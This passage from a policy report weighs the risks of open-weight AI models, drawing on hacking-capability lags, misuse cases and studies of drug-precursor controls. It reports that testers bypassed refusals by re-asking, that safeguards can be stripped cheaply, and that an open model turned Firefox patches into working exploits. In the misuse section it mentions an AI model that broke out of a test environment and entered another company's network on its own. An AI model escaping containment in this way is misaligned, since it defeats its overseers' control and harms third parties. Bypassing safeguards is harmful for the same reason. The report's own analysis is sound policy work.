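The lag may be longer for hacking partly because one developer intended it to be. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. The best open model for general work is therefore not the best one for hacking. Lee and Barry's estimate is based on Z.AI's GLM-5.3.

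Some of the disagreement is measurement error. Edwards and Emberson's data put Kimi K2.6 between 148 and 159 points. The bottom of that range is below the score of GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier, and the top is above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days later. Averages over several models are steadier, but a one-month difference between two estimates still means very little.

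The choice of tests can matter even more. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches DeepSeek V3, an open model from December 2024, with a closed model almost ten months older. SemiAnalysis's *Are open models catching up?* matches the same model with GPT-4o, which was seven months older.

For the same reason, nobody can say with much confidence whether the lag is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from its range of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, shows a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

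### What the number of months leaves out

A person who can download a model can't necessarily run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At one byte each, the parameters would fill 3 terabytes, nearly a hundred times the memory of a home computer with 32 gigabytes. Even Moonshot ran short of computing power for the previous version, Kimi K3. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling it.

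Most people who want to use the largest open models have to rent computers or pay a company that hosts the model, and both leave a customer record. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best closed models within a year. So a capability might appear in open models three to seven months after the best closed models have it, but take up to a year to appear in models that run on a home computer.

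The lag also doesn't measure differences in price. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, the UK AI Security Institute paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 per task for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the same money, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with the open model for each one with the closed model. This matters for attacks that can be repeated cheaply until one works.

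Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. If so, the best open model lags the best model in existence by more than any of these estimates, though outsiders can't measure by how much.

Finally, the lag between two models doesn't show whether either is dangerous. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do and not only by how far behind they are. This seems right, since a model a year behind a very dangerous one may still be dangerous. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

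### The time defenders have

The lag matters for policy because it gives defenders time to prepare. Software companies can use a closed model to find and fix their own weaknesses before the same capability appears in an open model that anyone can download and keep.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a closed model that it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend on roughly fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can build attacks on known weaknesses. In July, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that it could not predict from its own estimate whether open models would make the same jump.

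They did so quickly. According to a 2026 report by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, an American developer tested GLM-5.3 in September and found it comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks without help. Defenders had therefore had about five months. Lee and Barry's figure of six to seven months is compatible with this because they counted back from mid-October.

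Open models' safeguards have not kept up with their capabilities. The models only occasionally refused requests from the UK AI Security Institute's testers, who got past the refusals by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

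Whether five months is enough depends on who has to act. A large software company can fix a serious flaw in days, but its customers then have to install the fix. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested how dangerous that delay is in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*. GLM-5.3 identified flaws in the Firefox browser from the published fixes and turned them into working attacks before users had received the updates. This cost about $1,000 per release. An attacker would still have had to get Firefox users to visit a prepared website.

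The same lag helps much less in biology. Nobody can make people immune by sending out a software update, and the institutions involved move slowly. The new US policy on DNA screening, for example, takes full effect eleven months after its publication, longer than every estimate of the lag in the table.

### Who uses open-weight models

Most known use of released models is ordinary business. The House chairs examined the American companies Airbnb, DoorDash, a delivery firm, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what Airbnb and DoorDash disclosed. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 customer support cases and calls. DoorDash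 had used 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months.

Neither company had paid the models' developers, so sales figures, the usual measure of how widely people use a product, leave out almost all use of this kind. The House chairs add that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They conclude that Chinese models are already in wide use across the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track.

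The three cases support the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The chairs selected companies that they knew or suspected were using Chinese models, so the cases can't show what share of American companies use them. The chairs also have a position to defend, since they want the country to rely on American models instead.

TBS Graduates' *How China's open-source AI is quietly reshaping global tech* reports that Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Download counts are a fair guide to which models developers prefer, but they are a poor measure of how many people a model affects. A program that fetches the same file every night adds to the count each time, while Airbnb could serve all its customers from one download.

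### Misuse of closed models

The most detailed reports of misuse come from the developers of closed models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. That November it attributed a spying campaign against about 30 targets to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls this the first large spying campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. Anthropic said that only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and that it closed the accounts and warned the victims.

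The spies mostly used ordinary hacking tools that anyone can download, and Claude operated them. The capability was therefore assembled from a closed model and public components. Anthropic could stop the operation because it still controlled the model.

OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks of abusive users by October 2025. It said these users were mostly using AI to speed up methods they already had, so the marginal risk in many of these cases may have been small.

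### Misuse of open-weight models

Fewer public cases clearly involve open weights. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that sent requests to one of Alibaba's open Qwen models while running. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face's online service, so a company could see or block the requests.

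Sexual images of children are a much larger problem. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and has them removed, reported in 2023 that offenders were making them with openly available models on their own computers. Nobody could observe the models being used, but the foundation's analysts could find the images when offenders shared them, so this kind of misuse is better documented than most.

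### The South Korean bank attacks

In the clearest recent case of misuse, somebody used open models, a closed model and public software to break into several South Korean financial companies in late September and early October 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) summarises early reports that at least seven institutions and 68,000 people were affected. A week later the financial regulator counted 16 firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026).

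*Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found the attacker had used a Chinese-made program for testing network security together with an open DeepSeek model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Security staff lawfully use such testing programs every day, and programmers use all the other tools.

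South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said that people can now hack with AI even without specialised skills. He may be right, but this case is weak evidence for it, because the police had not yet identified the attacker and didn't know whether it was one person or a group. The regulator also found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms it reviewed, so some of the targets may have been easy to hack.

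The case doesn't establish that the attack depended on published weights either. DeepSeek and Z.AI also sell access to their models as online services, where they can see a customer's activity as well as Anthropic can. Published weights matter most when an attacker runs the model privately or has removed its safeguards. But if either developer had closed the attacker's account, the attacker could have continued with a downloaded copy.

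For other incidents, the public doesn't know what kind of model was involved. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026, but doesn't identify the model. It also describes an AI model that broke out of a test environment in July and got into another company's network. Booz Allen says the model acted on its own, so this was a serious failure of control rather than misuse in the usual sense.

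### Did anything change after GLM-5.3?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, argued in the autumn that the warnings about them had been exaggerated. GLM-5.3, which was about as capable as Mythos Preview, had had public weights for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He still expects open models to speed up an existing problem more than to create a new kind of disaster.

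The surge in flaws reported in October could be a sign that defenders are using AI well, since people who report a flaw publicly usually want it fixed. But one would also expect a surge shortly before attackers start using the same flaws, so the reports don't settle the argument. A month is also a short time to wait for signs of attacks, because intruders often stay in a network for weeks before anyone notices them.

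Lambert makes a stronger point when he says that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. If the other steps stay hard, they limit how much an attacker gains from help with that one, as in the worked example of a knowledge step and a physical step.

### Why the counts cannot be compared

Nobody monitors models on private computers the way Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own services, so these cases don't show that criminals prefer closed models.

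Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse involving closed models and 1,000 involving open ones, and investigators learn of 30 per cent of the closed-model cases and 2 per cent of the open-model cases. The public would hear of 300 cases involving closed models and 20 involving open ones. But those 20 reports could also come from a total of only 40 open-model cases, half of which were discovered. Without an estimate of the share that investigators miss, the count is compatible with open models accounting for a small part of all misuse or half of it.

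Misuse reports from developers of closed models are also incomplete. A developer sees only the abuse that its staff and software detect, and it chooses which cases to publish. It may want to look vigilant, or to avoid looking like a supplier to criminals. A company that sells closed models also benefits commercially if governments see open models as dangerous, although this doesn't make its reports false.

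The spies in Anthropic's 2025 report used a closed model through a service that could identify and ban them, when they could have run an open model in private. Presumably they thought the better model was worth the risk, or did not expect to be caught. As open models get closer to the best closed ones, careful attackers have less reason to accept that risk, so developers might report fewer cases even if attacks became more common.

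Better evidence would have to come from places where misuse leaves traces. CrowdStrike could identify the models used in the South Korean attacks because it had records of the attacker's sessions. Hosting companies can look for abuse by their own customers. The UK AI Security Institute describes research on identifying which model another was derived from and on hiding identifying marks in a model's weights, which could help investigators trace a copy. They would have to recover the copy first, and people can get round these techniques with some effort.

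## Before-and-after studies of component controls

Investigators can trace the components of an attack that happened, but not of one abandoned because a component was hard to get. Researchers therefore estimate how much a control prevents by comparing outcomes before and after it starts. Controls on chemicals used to make illegal drugs have an especially long record of such studies, because hospitals, police and laboratories regularly collect data on drugs.

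### Separating a rule's effect from other changes

In an invented example, a state restricts a component used in illegal workshops, and the number of workshops that police find falls from 100 a year to 60. In a neighbouring state without the rule, the number falls from 100 to 80. Something else was probably reducing workshops in both states, so the best estimate is that the rule reduced the number by 20 a year, not 40. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both states would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

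Substitution can violate that assumption. If some producers had moved next door, raising the number of workshops there from 100 to 120, the same subtraction would give an estimated reduction of 60, even though the two states together would have lost only 20. Researchers therefore also check prices, drug use and hospital admissions, which indicate whether people can still get the final product.

A national rule affects every state, so researchers often use other drugs, rather than other states, as the comparison. If hospital admissions for methamphetamine fall sharply while those for heroin and cocaine don't, a general change in policing or drug use probably isn't the cause.

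### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Illegal producers make methamphetamine from precursors, chemicals that become part of the finished drug. Some precursors are also ingredients of cold medicines. In 1995 the US authorities closed a company that was diverting precursors to illegal producers, and in August of that year they began to regulate tablets that earlier rules had exempted. *Drug Market Crackdowns* (Porreca, 2024) reports seizures of 830 million tablets over 1994 and 1995, plus 25 tonnes of precursor in 1995.

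Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, measured what followed in California.

| Measure | Change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |
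| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Near the earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell, by 55 per cent. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. Judged by price alone, the shortage was over by the end of the year, but its effects on health lasted considerably longer.

The control almost certainly caused the shortage. *Does regulating drug precursors affect illicit drug markets?*, a 2025 review of the field by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray, reports that hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change. Porreca describes the same study as showing that users switched to other drugs, but also says that treatment admissions for methamphetamine rose, which contradicts the paper's own summary. The study cannot separate the effects of the new rule from those of the company's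 closure, because the two came so close together.

*Parental Substance Use and Foster Care* (Cunningham and Finlay, 2012) helps explain why the control worked and why its effect faded. As late as 2004, nine factories made most of the world's supply of the two main precursors, so there were few sources to watch. But the 1995 rule covered only one of the two, and producers could use either. The uncontrolled precursor was found in 2 per cent of laboratory seizures in 1994, and by 1996 it was the main precursor in almost half of them.

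Congress extended the controls to the second precursor in late 1997. The national price rise that followed was smaller than the one in 1995 but lasted about twelve months instead of six. Cunningham and Finlay used the price data to date the start and end of each shortage. They found that the second shortage started in April 1998, about four months after the rule was fully in force. That delay makes it slightly more plausible that something other than the rule caused the shortage.

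### Limits on cold medicines

Small producers could still buy cold medicines in shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them out of reach. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook of buyers.

Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) could make a much better comparison in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* than a single national rule would have allowed. They estimate that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. Domestic production fell by only about 25 per cent because the laws affected small laboratories most. They found no evidence of a change in the drug's quality-adjusted price, in positive drug tests at workplaces and hospitals, or in drug arrests.

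People were apparently getting methamphetamine from elsewhere. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) reported that imports from Mexico rose at about the same time. The laws seem to have done little to reduce drug use, but Dobkin and colleagues still count them as a partial success because fewer home laboratories means less toxic waste and fewer contaminated houses.

Giommoni and colleagues also summarise a 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, which directly measured how far imports replaced domestic production. The controls raised the cost of domestic production by 114 to 190 per cent. In the areas farthest from the Mexican border, imports then grew from about 40 per cent of the market to between 60 and 75 per cent. This switch prevented 62 to 83 per cent of the price rise that the controls would otherwise have caused. Freylejer and Orr still found price increases of 30 to 55 per cent, whereas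 Dobkin and colleagues found none, so the two studies differ on how completely imports replaced domestic production.

The methamphetamine supply seems to have recovered almost completely later. Mexico News Daily's *Methamphetamine is new drug of choice in Mexico's domestic market* reports that Mexican groups switched to precursors that were harder to control and made a purer, cheaper product. American producers could not compete, and DEA recorded only 890 domestic methamphetamine incidents in 2019. DEA's *CY 2023 Methamphetamine Annual Report* (2025) gives an average purity of 95.5 per cent for the seized samples that DEA studied in detail that year. Purity was 90 per cent before the 1995 shortage. The 2023 samples came from seizures averaging about 17 kilograms, so street purity may be lower, but the drug is plainly not scarce.

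Blemings and Cunningham (2024), in *Temporary gains and permanent costs in methamphetamine precursor control*, judge that the controls were probably justified at first. The benefits then weakened as producers found other supplies, while people with colds, who couldn't adapt in the same way, continued to face the restrictions. This is a good argument for giving component controls an expiry date, or at least reviewing them after a few years.

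### Longer effects, and doubts about them

Giommoni and colleagues found 26 studies that met their standards, covering 37 controls or police actions. They class 14 of these as effective.

| Where the control applied | Number studied | Number effective |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
| Retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closure of a supplier | 2 | 2 |

The table suggests that controlling a few large sellers is better than controlling many shops, though the evidence is probably less clear than the table makes it look. The review counts one of the two closures, in 1995, separately from the wholesale rule of the same summer, so one shortage appears twice. On the other hand, some retail rules count as effective because they reduced the number of laboratories, even though the drug stayed just as available. In Mississippi, for example, a prescription requirement cut laboratory seizures by at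 least half without affecting the price.

The other closure was in 2007, when Mexican authorities acted against a pharmaceutical company accused of importing precursors illegally. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 56 per cent in Mexico and 48 per cent in Texas. A near-total Mexican ban on the same precursors in 2008 had much less effect. Perhaps the company had been the main source, leaving less for the ban to cut off.

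The longest-lasting effects were on cocaine. In 2006 the US government restricted a chemical that cocaine producers could use as a direct substitute for one it already controlled. Cocaine prices then doubled, purity fell by 35 per cent, and the number of Americans who had used cocaine in the past year fell by 32 per cent. None of these measures recovered much over the five to eight years that researchers followed them. In the required-steps model, this is the expected result of removing the last good alternative for a step.

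*The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) gives reasons for caution about this result. Cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the coca field to an American street, yet the effect appeared almost immediately. Colombia also changed its strategy in 2006 to concentrate on laboratories and trafficking. Over the next three years its cocaine seizures rose by 60 per cent and its laboratory closures by 26 per cent. A comparison with heroin or marijuana can't rule out the Colombian campaign as the cause, because that campaign, like the precursor regulation, targeted cocaine.

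Giommoni also points out that the same research team dated the start of Mexico's controls to November 2005 in two papers and to January 2005 in a third, where the earlier date matched a sharp change in the data. Giommoni has no evidence of manipulation and finds the team's results on American methamphetamine in the 1990s convincing. Still, a researcher who can choose the start date after seeing the data can find an effect too easily. Registering the date and the method in advance would prevent this.

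Some controls had no visible benefit. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear effect on arrests or non-fatal poisonings after the Czech government restricted retail sales of precursors. Trafficking appears to have passed to more organised groups, which bought precursors in neighbouring countries. After each of two Canadian precursor rules in 2003, the purity of methamphetamine in the United States rose by about 15 percentage points. One suggested reason is that larger producers replaced small ones, but Giommoni doubts the evidence supports this.

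### Ghost guns after the kit rule

Police reported 1,629 suspected ghost guns to ATF in 2017 and 27,490 in 2023. These figures also include devices that convert a gun to automatic fire. Some of the rise probably came from police learning to recognise and report such weapons, but cities' own counts also rose steeply. The Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new ‘ghost gun’ bans won’t stop the surge* reports that Baltimore police recovered 7 ghost guns in 2018 and 201 in 2021, and that Chicago's count went from 2 in 2016 to 455 in 2021.

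Ghost guns are still a small share of the guns police recover. In *ATF Data Reveals PMFs Account for a Fraction of Firearm Traces*, an article for a gun-rights group, Weingarten (2025) calculates that they made up 5.4 per cent of the guns ATF traced in 2023.

The federal rule on kits took effect in August 2022. The Smoking Gun, an advocacy site, gives a combined total of 54,722 recoveries for 2022 and 2023. Subtracting the 27,490 recoveries in 2023 leaves 27,232 in 2022. The national count rose by only about 1 per cent in 2023, the rule's first full year, after growing almost seventeenfold over the previous five years.

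Several places recorded falls:

- California's recoveries were more than 23 per cent below their 2021 peak by 2023, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. The Smoking Gun puts the fall at 28 per cent.
- Los Angeles recorded a drop of 50 per cent from 2022, also according to The Smoking Gun.
- San Diego County recovered 207 ghost guns in 2022, 210 in 2023 and 129 in 2024, as Times of San Diego (2025) reports.
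- Recoveries of guns made from the products of Polymer80, the company behind the "Buy Build Shoot" kit, fell by 43 per cent between 2022 and 2024, according to Everytown.

The kit rule's contribution to these falls is much harder to determine. California's decline began in 2022, when the federal rule applied for less than five months and the state was introducing strict laws of its own. San Diego County's count fell by 22 per cent that year, then barely changed in the rule's first full year. The county credits its later success to a combination of targeted enforcement, legal action and prevention. Polymer80 was also facing lawsuits.

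The timing doesn't rule out an effect either, because a limit on new kits doesn't affect kits people already own. According to Everytown, half of traced crime guns turn up more than three years after their first retail sale. If ghost guns are similar, most of the rule's effect on recoveries would come years after its effect on sales.

Crime was also falling nationally. ATF cites preliminary figures for the first three quarters of 2024 in which murders fell by 17.5 per cent and robberies by 7.8 per cent. San Diego County's 39 per cent fall in ghost guns that year is larger than either, but national crime rates are only a rough guide to one county. Ghost guns as a share of all the guns police recover would be a more informative measure, because that share should stay about the same if less crime were the only cause.

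A stronger study would apply the method that Dobkin and colleagues used for cold medicines, comparing states that had restricted kits before August 2022 with states that had not. The federal rule should have made more difference in the states without earlier restrictions. None of the counts above includes this comparison.

Some evidence also suggests that people switched from kits to 3D printing. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that ATF found a 36 per cent decline in the kit route between 2022 and 2023, while more people were using 3D printers. If the 36 per cent refers to recovered guns, other types must have increased, because the national total stayed steady. Everytown lists printed guns and conversion devices among the weapons that police are finding more often. The national total combines these with guns made from kits, so it doesn't show how many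 were printed. A rise in printed guns doesn't prove that the same people switched, since printers also became cheaper and better in those years.

### Explosives precursors in Europe

The European Union has restricted the sale of chemicals that people can use to make explosives since September 2014. Many of these chemicals have household, garden or hobby uses. Members of the public can buy the restricted ones above set concentrations only if their country offers licences and grants them one. Sellers must report suspicious transactions. Stricter rules that took effect in February 2021 give them 24 hours to do so and extend the reporting duty to online marketplaces.

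In a 2017 review, the European Commission concluded that the first set of rules had helped to reduce the threat, citing smaller amounts of the chemicals on the market and more reports of suspicious transactions. The smaller amounts are good evidence that the rules made the chemicals harder to get. The increase in reports is ambiguous, because reports rise if sellers become more alert but also if more people try to buy the chemicals for bombs. Neither measures attacks, and terrorists still used homemade explosives in Brussels in 2016.

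Countries applied the first rules differently, some imposing a ban and others using licences or a register of buyers. The Commission treated these differences as a weakness because a buyer could go to a more lenient country. Researchers could use them to compare systems, but bombings are too rare for the comparison to show much. If a country averaged one bombing every five years, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in the next five even if the rules had no effect. An evaluation could more usefully examine whether the plotters in foiled attacks had tried to buy restricted chemicals, and what they did when a seller refused.

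### Few sellers and few substitutes

Shostack's *It's hard to change a market* quotes Dobkin and Nicosia, who attributed the 1995 success to "a highly concentrated input supply market". They expected it to be hard to repeat with cocaine and heroin, whose sources are less centralised. In the later studies, however, controls on chemicals for those two drugs appeared to last longer, up to five years for heroin after a 1989 law, while most methamphetamine controls faded within two years.

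If those studies are right, the number of sellers probably determines how large a control's effect is, and the quality of the substitutes determines how long the effect lasts. Methamphetamine producers could change ingredients or move to another country. Giommoni and colleagues point out that heroin and cocaine producers have fewer chemicals they can use and can't relocate as easily. This explanation fits the results well, but it rests on very few cases, and the cocaine case is the most doubtful.

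Another reason drug controls can work quickly is that producers use up their precursors and have to keep buying more. A stored kit stays usable for years, and a downloaded AI model never runs out. For AI, the drug studies are therefore more relevant to things a model's user has to keep buying, such as laboratory supplies or rented computing power.

The published studies are also a biased sample of controls. Dobkin and colleagues warn that the 1995 shortage was probably among the largest and most abrupt in any developed country in 40 years, which makes it a poor guide to the effects of ordinary controls. Of the 26 studies in the 2025 review, 20 concern the United States and 23 concern methamphetamine. None covers fentanyl, and the most recent control studied dates from 2010. Producers have since started using chemicals designed to avoid the lists of controlled substances.

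Small effects are hard to see in such data. If hospital admissions normally vary by 10 per cent from month to month, researchers will easily notice a 50 per cent fall but may miss a 5 per cent fall. If the control covers a drug sold to millions of people, a 5 per cent fall might not justify the burden on lawful buyers. But a control that made one in twenty would-be attackers give up on a weapon that could kill thousands might be well worth having, and a before-and-after study would almost certainly fail to detect its effect.

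## Policies on releasing model weights

Drug controls worked best where there were few suppliers and drug producers had to keep buying from them. Neither condition holds for published weights, so policies on open-weight models focus on the decision to publish or on who may use a model afterwards.

| Policy | Who decides | Test | Models already published | Models published abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
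| Free publication | The developer | None in law | Stay available | Stay available |
| Voluntary testing | The developer, after hearing from testers | Whatever the two sides agree | Not covered | Covered only if the developer volunteers |
| Staged release | The developer | Results at each stage | Not covered | Not covered |
| Duties above a threshold | Lawmakers set the duties and developers carry them out | Computing power, revenue or capability | Some laws allow extra time to comply | Covered on paper if offered in the country |
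| Licence to publish | A government agency | Whether the risk is acceptable | Copies stay in circulation | Outside the agency's reach |
| Ban on use | The government, as lawmaker or as customer | Usually who made the model | Users must stop | The main target |

The order runs only roughly from least to most restrictive. A ban that applies to government contractors affects far fewer people than a licence that every developer needs.

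### Free publication

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of whether the government should restrict open model weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded in July 2024 that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence on what open models can do, compare it with risk thresholds, and act if a model crosses one.

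This policy was reasonable in 2024, when open models were weaker and most claims about their dangers lacked a baseline. But officials may learn that a model has crossed a threshold by studying it after its release, when they can restrict only the next one.

Supporters of free publication argue that it benefits research, competition, independence and defence, and the evidence is perhaps strongest for research. Outsiders can retrain an open model, examine its internal workings or test how well its safeguards resist removal, which a closed service rarely allows. The experiments on filtered training data and on combined models depended on this kind of access. But many of them used fairly small or old models, so they support having good open models more than publishing the very best one immediately.

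Open models compete on price. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, as approaching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Airbnb and DoorDash had used Chinese models without paying the models' developers. But technology giants can also use openness to entrench themselves, as Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) point out, so it does not always spread power. For example, a company that earns its money from selling chips or renting out computers can afford to give models away and undercut rivals that have only models to sell.

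The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models is good evidence for the value of independence. The US government placed the models under an export-control order that restricted access based on users' nationality. Because the company could not practically enforce such a rule on a shared service, it switched both models off worldwide, as The Next Web reports. Customers lost access for a time because of a dispute in Washington, whereas a hospital or foreign ministry running a downloaded model would have been able to keep using it.

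The evidence on whether open weights help defenders is mixed. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks have publicly supported open weights, and defenders who can run a model privately do not have to reveal their weaknesses to a supplier. But attackers get the same model on the same day. Researchers used GLM-5.3, an open model, to turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks before users had updated, so the advantage went to whoever moved faster. Defenders had about five months to prepare for hacking at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview only because the first model capable of it was closed.

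### Voluntary testing before release

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary arrangement. The National Security Agency runs classified tests of models' hacking ability, and its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting up this arrangement authorises a mandatory licence to develop or publish a model.

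According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some people involved wanted mandatory testing. David Sacks, a White House adviser, secured the voluntary version and the short, 30-day window. That is long enough for automated tests but not for a study like the laboratory trial with 153 beginners, which took eight weeks. The order's definition also covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous in biology could fall outside it.

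The administration finished the detailed framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Reporters learned that it leaves out open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the text explicitly rules out any reading that would restrict an open model after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models later.

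If the exemption were based on reversibility, it would apply to closed models rather than open ones. Once an open model is released, its developer can no longer fix a fault in every copy, so testers have to find it beforehand. A fault they miss in a closed model can still be found and fixed after release.

The practical argument for the exemption is that the best open models are Chinese. A lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never going to work for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen, because it depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill. That is true, but American developers do want that goodwill, so the argument doesn't justify exempting their open models.

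### Release in stages

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and reported finding no strong evidence of misuse in between. In August, two graduate students at Brown University published their own replica of the largest version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Holding back the largest version therefore protected the public for at most six of the nine months that OpenAI withheld it.

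The same limit applies today with larger sums. Releasing a model in stages can still be useful, because a developer that first offers it as a service can watch how people try to abuse it. The developer won't see all the abuse, since a careful criminal can wait until the weights can be downloaded.

Developers can also publish a small version of a model and keep the large one, or give universities the weights under contract before anyone else. Nobel and colleagues argue that the debate wrongly assumes a model is either open or closed. They are right about most components of an AI system, such as data and code, which a developer can share in many combinations. Publishing the weights is closer to all or nothing, because one unrestricted download is enough to make them public.

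Staged release gives a developer more information, but no outside standard for when to stop. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages and ended by publishing a model about as good at building attacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. The two companies apparently reached opposite conclusions about similar abilities. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China also say that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

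### Duties on the most capable models

The European Union's AI Act sets some legal requirements for developers of general-purpose models. These took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Every developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence along with basic information about the model.

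The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply whether the weights are open or closed.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the Act. Developers who sign it agree to make safeguards robust against fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. The possible precautions it lists include withholding the weights at first. Signatories must also protect the weights from theft until they publish them. Meta, then the leading American publisher of open models, refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

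Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence is not free and open-source if it requires big users to make a separate commercial agreement. The House chairs report that some new Chinese licences include this requirement, so developers who use them may lose the lighter treatment in Europe even for models below the risk threshold.

The Act has two gaps for open-weight models. First, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing safeguards costs a few thousand dollars, while training a leading model costs hundreds of millions, so the person who makes a model dangerous will almost never reach that threshold. Second, the Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but with open weights that would remove only the official download. Models already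 on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

In the United States, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report their risk assessments when they release a model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. The law covers open-weight releases because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. Its requirement that large developers describe how they secure model weights applies only to unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

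Neither state requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. A company can honestly describe a serious risk, release the model anyway, and still comply with California's law, though the description would be damaging if someone sued. The laws may also change. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, and *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that compulsory disclosure may violate free speech.

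Thresholds based on computing power or revenue are easy to check but measure danger badly. A developer can reach a given ability with much less computing power by training a model on another model's outputs, a method called distillation. Revenue is also a poor measure because a small company's model can do as much harm as a large company's once both are on a public website.

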